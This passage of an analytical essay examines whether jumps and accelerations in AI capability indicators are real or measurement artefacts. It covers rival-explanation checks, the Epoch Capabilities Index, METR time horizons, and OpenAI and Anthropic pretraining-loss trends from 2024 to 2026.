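Following Schupbach's criterion, one can examine a cluster of jumps by looking for the easiest test that could rule out a rival explanation. Someone worried about malware shouldn't wait for all such tests, because a model that reliably writes malware is dangerous whether or not the ability appeared suddenly.

To see how much the checks could help, suppose the 0.25 chance of shared measurement conditions is made up of 0.10 for the metric, 0.05 for small test sets, 0.05 for wide gaps between model sizes, 0.03 for luck in training and 0.02 for causes nobody has thought of. Suppose also that each check completely rules out the explanation it tests for, and that a real change would always pass. Like the earlier figures, these are illustrative.

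| Check | Rival it removes | Result that removes it | Probability of a real change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the saved outputs | Shared metric | Smooth scores bend at the same model | 0.63 |
| Add test items | Small test sets | Smaller models still score at zero or chance | 0.71 |
| Test intermediate sizes | Wide gaps between models | The benchmarks still jump together, over a narrow range of sizes | 0.83 |
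| Repeat with new seeds | Luck in one training run | The jumps recur in nearly every run | 0.93 |

The probability stops at 0.93 because of the 0.02 assigned to unknown causes. Any method based on elimination has this weakness, since it can only rule out explanations that someone has listed.

Rescoring takes almost no work if the developer saved the models' probabilities as well as their answers. The answers alone are enough to calculate token edit distance, but not log-probability or Brier score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pattern that would point to the metric as the cause: exact match jumps while token-level probability follows a smooth power law. If that happens on all five benchmarks, steady improvement is enough to explain the jumps, and there is less reason to run the other checks. But the answer can differ from task to task. Berti and colleagues list French–English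 translation among the tasks that show discontinuities despite the argument about metrics.

The result can also depend on which smooth score is used. An earlier study found that the perplexity of the correct options improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reject this measure for multiple-choice questions because it doesn't measure whether the model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. A Brier score can improve merely because a model becomes less confident. The developer should therefore choose the smooth score before seeing the results and compare it with the score that guessing would produce.

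Adding test items takes more work, because someone has to write the questions and run the old models again. If a model fails all of n problems, we can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. A hundred failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of almost 3 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to lower the limit to 0.1 percent. Newly written questions can also rule out leaked answers as a rival explanation, because they can't have been in the training data.

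Testing intermediate sizes usually requires new training runs. To divide an eightfold gap into three twofold steps, the developer has to train two more models, at two and four times the smaller size. Together they use about 75 percent as much compute as the largest model if every model sees the same amount of text, or about 31 percent if the amount of text grows in proportion to size. If the five benchmarks then rise at different sizes, the gap had made their jumps look simultaneous. If they still rise together, the gap doesn't explain the cluster, though a shared metric could if nobody has rescored the outputs.

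New seeds are the most expensive check because each one requires a whole training run. The developer has to repeat both models, since a lucky run of the larger or an unlucky run of the smaller could produce the whole cluster of jumps. If the larger model had only an even chance of gaining the ability, all five of five runs would gain it about 3 percent of the time. Five seeds at each size would therefore be reasonably good evidence, but would require eight more training runs.

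## Faster progress on several AI indicators from 2024 to 2026

Two widely watched measures of AI progress began to rise faster in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster, but the measures of capability did not speed up with it. The p^L formula doesn't directly apply to these changes because they are changes in slope over time, not jumps between model sizes. A shared measurement effect could still have made the two measures speed up together in 2024.

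### How pass-or-fail results become an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. If α is 0.1, a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, 73 percent on one that is 10 points easier, and 88 percent on one that is 20 points easier. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable.

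METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. METR uses about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts a task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits this curve to each model's results:

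success rate = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, a model succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

Scoring whole tasks as pass or fail makes the horizon grow exponentially, but it doesn't by itself make that growth speed up. In the calculation by Sinha and colleagues, the horizon is the number of steps a model completes half the time, which is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step when that rate is small. If the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. The horizon starts doubling faster only if the error rate starts halving faster.

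The ECI needs a different check, because its S-shaped curve may not match how scores rise. The table compares this curve with the exact-match curve from the mirage argument. Each row is an equal step in capability under the ECI's formula. The last column shows how much the natural logarithm of model size must grow to produce the same rise in score if exact match follows the p^L model with a = 1.

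| Rise in score | Step on the ECI's curve | Step on the exact-match curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 12% | 1 | 0.36 |
| 12% to 27% | 1 | 0.48 |
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 0.64 |
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 0.79 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.96 |

If scores follow the exact-match curve and the logarithm of model size grows steadily, they pass through the early steps quickly and the later ones slowly. The ECI's formula would then show a slowdown on a single benchmark, so the distortion at the centre of the mirage argument is in the wrong direction to explain an acceleration. The effect on the whole index is harder to work out with many overlapping benchmarks, since some are at the bottom of their curves while others are near the top.

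### What the two measures have in common

The ECI and the time horizon overlap less in their tasks than in the models they cover and the assumptions behind them:

| | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Many benchmarks by different designers | One suite, about 85 percent of it private |
| Where difficulty comes from | The models' own scores | How long people take |
| Fitting | All models and benchmarks together | Each model separately |
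| Curve | Logistic | Logistic |
| Models that set the trend | The best at each date | The best at each date |

The most useful difference between the ECI and METR's measure is where their difficulty estimates come from. If benchmark designers misjudge what is hard for models, the error can affect the ECI without changing METR's human completion times. METR's measure has its own weakness, because a task that takes people twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard for AI.

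*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI models with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

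Suppose a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans normally adds 1 unit of difficulty, but going from 3 to 30 minutes adds only 0.2. If a model series' ability rises by 0.5 units a year, its time horizon would normally take two years to grow tenfold, but only about five months to grow from 3 to 30 minutes. The horizon would grow faster over that range and then return to its old rate, even though ability rose at a steady pace throughout. Such a range could distort the date and size of an apparent acceleration, but it couldn't keep the horizon growing faster for years.

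The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower. When METR changed all the results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

Trends in time horizons are more reliable than single horizons because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled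 people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the longest tasks would take a typical person longer than METR estimated, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the ECI grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent from October 2024. Epoch AI describes the two results as consistent and notes that they roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

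*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's updated estimates, describes a larger speed-up. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For recent models, the doubling time is about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A 40 percent speed-up would shorten the doubling time only from seven months to five. Estimates of the acceleration therefore vary considerably even for one indicator, depending on which models are used to calculate the earlier growth rate.

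The speedups in the two indicators also differ in size and timing. If the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon both rose in proportion to the same underlying ability, they would speed up by the same percentage at the same time, despite their different units. Instead, the estimated speedups are 90 and 40 percent, six months apart. The difference could come from noise, since only a few models set each trend, or from the uneven difficulty that Fithian found.

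April 2024 is also five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, because a fit whose two lines have to meet can put the break too early if scores also jumped. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the ECI's leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If reasoning models also brought a one-off gain of 3.3 points, the steeper line extended backwards would meet the shallower one in April.

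A common measurement artefact could explain the agreement instead. Benchmark designers write tests that separate the best current models, and developers train models to do well on existing tests. Both habits could affect the ECI and METR's tasks. If developers found a better way to train for easily checked problems in 2024, both measures would rise faster, even if abilities that neither one tests kept improving at the old pace. As in the earlier probability example, a second indicator exposed to the same artefact would do little to rule it out.

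In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the first three measures. A separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher than the line for other models and rose two to three times as fast, described these measures best. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate of growth.

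The three measures are not independent. Epoch AI took much of the data for the maths index from its own benchmark collection, which also supplies the ECI, and fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve to it. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes the problems convenient for both benchmarks and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

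Epoch AI ruled out one shared artefact. If a trend counts only models that set a new record, a developer can make progress look faster by releasing improvements in smaller instalments. The broad conclusions stayed the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with day-by-day estimates that fill in the gaps between record-setting releases, and with only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

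WeirdML is the exception, because a single straight line fitted its data best. Since Epoch AI also used a logistic curve for this index, that curve doesn't automatically create an acceleration. But WeirdML gives graded scores based on how accurately the model's program classifies data, while METR counts each attempt for the time horizon as a pass or a failure. This could suggest that the acceleration depends on pass-or-fail scoring.

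The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. A better test would apply both graded and pass-or-fail scoring to the same programs.

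### Different dates at OpenAI and Anthropic

The overall trend follows whichever company has the best model, so it can hide differences between companies. nostalgebraist pointed this out in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's ECI scores accelerated once, in mid-to-late 2024, when they began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's also accelerated once, by a similar factor, in late 2025. The leading score seemed to accelerate in 2024 because OpenAI was pulling ahead.

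A rough calculation from Epoch AI's scores gives similar results for 2024. The table shows the average gain in points a year between selected models:

| Company | To mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.5 (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) | 15.0 (GPT-4o to GPT-5.2) |
| Anthropic | 11.5 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 13.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) |

The early figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Claude 2 runs from 106 to 125.5 points, so Anthropic's early pace could have been anywhere between about 5 and 25 points a year. Its later pace also varied, from about 17 points a year up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 11 a year from there to Opus 4.5.

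If the pattern is real, it is evidence against several kinds of measurement artefact. A change in the benchmarks in 2024 should have affected both companies' models that year. A quirk of the scale around a particular score should have affected each company's models when they reached that score. OpenAI went from 128 points with GPT-4o to 135 with o1-preview, and Anthropic's models passed through the same range in late 2024 and early 2025, about a year before the break that nostalgebraist describes. Something specific to each company, such as a change in its training, fits the dates better.

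The different dates of the breaks are evidence against a quirk in the scoring, but they don't show that the scores fairly measure everything the models can do. Both companies may have improved faster mainly on the kinds of task that benchmarks favour. The breaks would also come at different dates if each company learned at a different time to train for problems with checkable answers.

The cause of Anthropic's break is also in dispute. METR examined Anthropic's progress using AECI, the company's internal version of the index. Davidson (2026) summarises the result in *Updates from METR report*: progress sped up roughly twofold, and METR guesses that this was mostly because AI was helping with the research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have reached large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024 came before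 AI agents were good enough to help much with research.

With so few models, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's acceleration was a jump or a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data well. dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough that the apparent break could be noise.

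### A break in loss but not in the indices

The pattern reversed in 2026. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Yet neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's summary of model ability, shows a break at that time.

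Under the mirage argument, a smooth score should improve steadily while a sharp one changes suddenly. Here, loss is the smooth score, yet its rate of improvement changed. All-or-nothing scoring can't have created this break, because loss gives graded credit for every token, but it could have helped to hide a matching break in the indices.

Tests become less informative when models pass nearly everything. On a benchmark of 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct answers adds 0.04 to α × (C − D) in the ECI's formula. Going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, about 18 times as much. One lucky answer near a perfect score can therefore look like substantial progress, which makes a real change of pace hard to detect. METR reports that its task suite is becoming saturated, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most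 relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

dprkay suggests another reason why an index might miss an acceleration. Benchmark designers respond to new models and developers respond to new benchmarks, and this may push ECI scores towards a straight line. If so, the same habits that could have exaggerated the acceleration of 2024 could have hidden one in 2026. That makes the suggestion hard to test, since it fits either result unless someone works out beforehand which way the effect should go.

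The missing break may be large, judging roughly from two OpenAI models that don't use long reasoning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists a loss of about 0.904 and an AECI score of 127 for GPT-4o, and a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137 for GPT-4.5. Loss fell by 0.028 as the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the extra fall of 0.134 a year since February 2026 would add nearly 50 points a year, several times the pace that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models. Noise in the indices is unlikely to hide a change that big. More probably, one pair of models is a poor guide, or a lower loss on OpenAI's code now brings smaller gains on benchmarks than it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

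### Output tokens and delayed pretraining

METR proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December 2026 by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance when they reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly changes. Because the ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, their scores reflect progress in both pretraining and token use, whereas loss reflects only progress in pretraining. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less than its full reports.

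An invented split shows how two uneven trends can add up to a straight line:

| Source of gain in the index, in points a year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | 2 | 9 |
| Better use of output tokens | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The hypothesis easily explains why the indices rose in 2024 and 2025 while loss barely moved. It explains 2026 less easily, because progress in using output tokens would have to slow down just as pretraining sped up. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI might have shifted researchers and computing power to pretraining. METR could test the hypothesis by giving old and new models the same limit on output tokens, set low enough to prevent long reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, a break in the scores should appear around February 2026.

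gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for the break in loss itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied the ideas it had accumulated and used computing power that had been growing in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

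OpenAI's figures fit this account fairly well. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart. It was still about 0.902 for o3, two years later. A single straight line from 2022 through 2025 averages that early drop with the flat stretch after it, giving a pace of 0.022 a year. The pace since February 2026, 0.156 a year, is seven times that average but only about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two models can't establish a trend, but much of the sevenfold ratio seems to come from the stall before the break.

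gw's account and METR's hypothesis are compatible, because they answer different questions. Delayed pretraining would explain why loss suddenly fell faster. It wouldn't explain why the indices failed to follow, unless output tokens or something else made up the difference. Nor does either account require a change in how anyone scored the benchmarks.

Loss can also have measurement problems. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how the company splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. A model with a total loss of 900 on a passage averages 0.90 per token if the passage is split into 1,000 tokens, but 0.95 if it is split into 950 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Such a change could have hidden some progress around 2024 and made the flat stretch look flatter. It can't explain a fall that continued through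 several models in 2026 unless the splitting changed again.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, more broadly, that the shape of the chart may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. Since all the models are measured on that sample, any peculiarity in it could affect all their results. Measuring the same models on several other texts would show whether the break is general.

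### Anthropic's figures and Kaplan's objections

Pachocki had published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to relying on it for the limits.

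One objection is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. The differences among OpenAI's models are larger:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

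GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o1 and o3 score higher, so ranking the models by loss would get the order of their capabilities badly wrong.

A flat pretraining loss doesn't show that the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is an artefact of scoring. Pretraining loss measures the base model, and the finished o3 can solve problems that its base model would usually get wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues described smooth scores that hardly change while scores based on right and wrong answers jump, they were rescoring the same answers. Testing for that pattern in o3 would require a smooth score for the finished model, such as its success rate over many attempts at each problem.

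Kaplan also objects that developers could change the number by organising training or formatting the test differently. A limit on loss might also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. These objections concern what would happen if companies had to meet a target, and aren't evidence that anyone distorted the published losses. However, differences in test format would make even honestly reported losses hard to compare.

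Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so one can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's view that a stall at OpenAI made its later acceleration look so dramatic.

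The two kinds of measure agree again in Anthropic's latest results. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the fall in loss, so this agreement is better evidence of a real advance than a rise on two similar indices would be. But this is only one model, and better reinforcement learning may explain part of its higher score.
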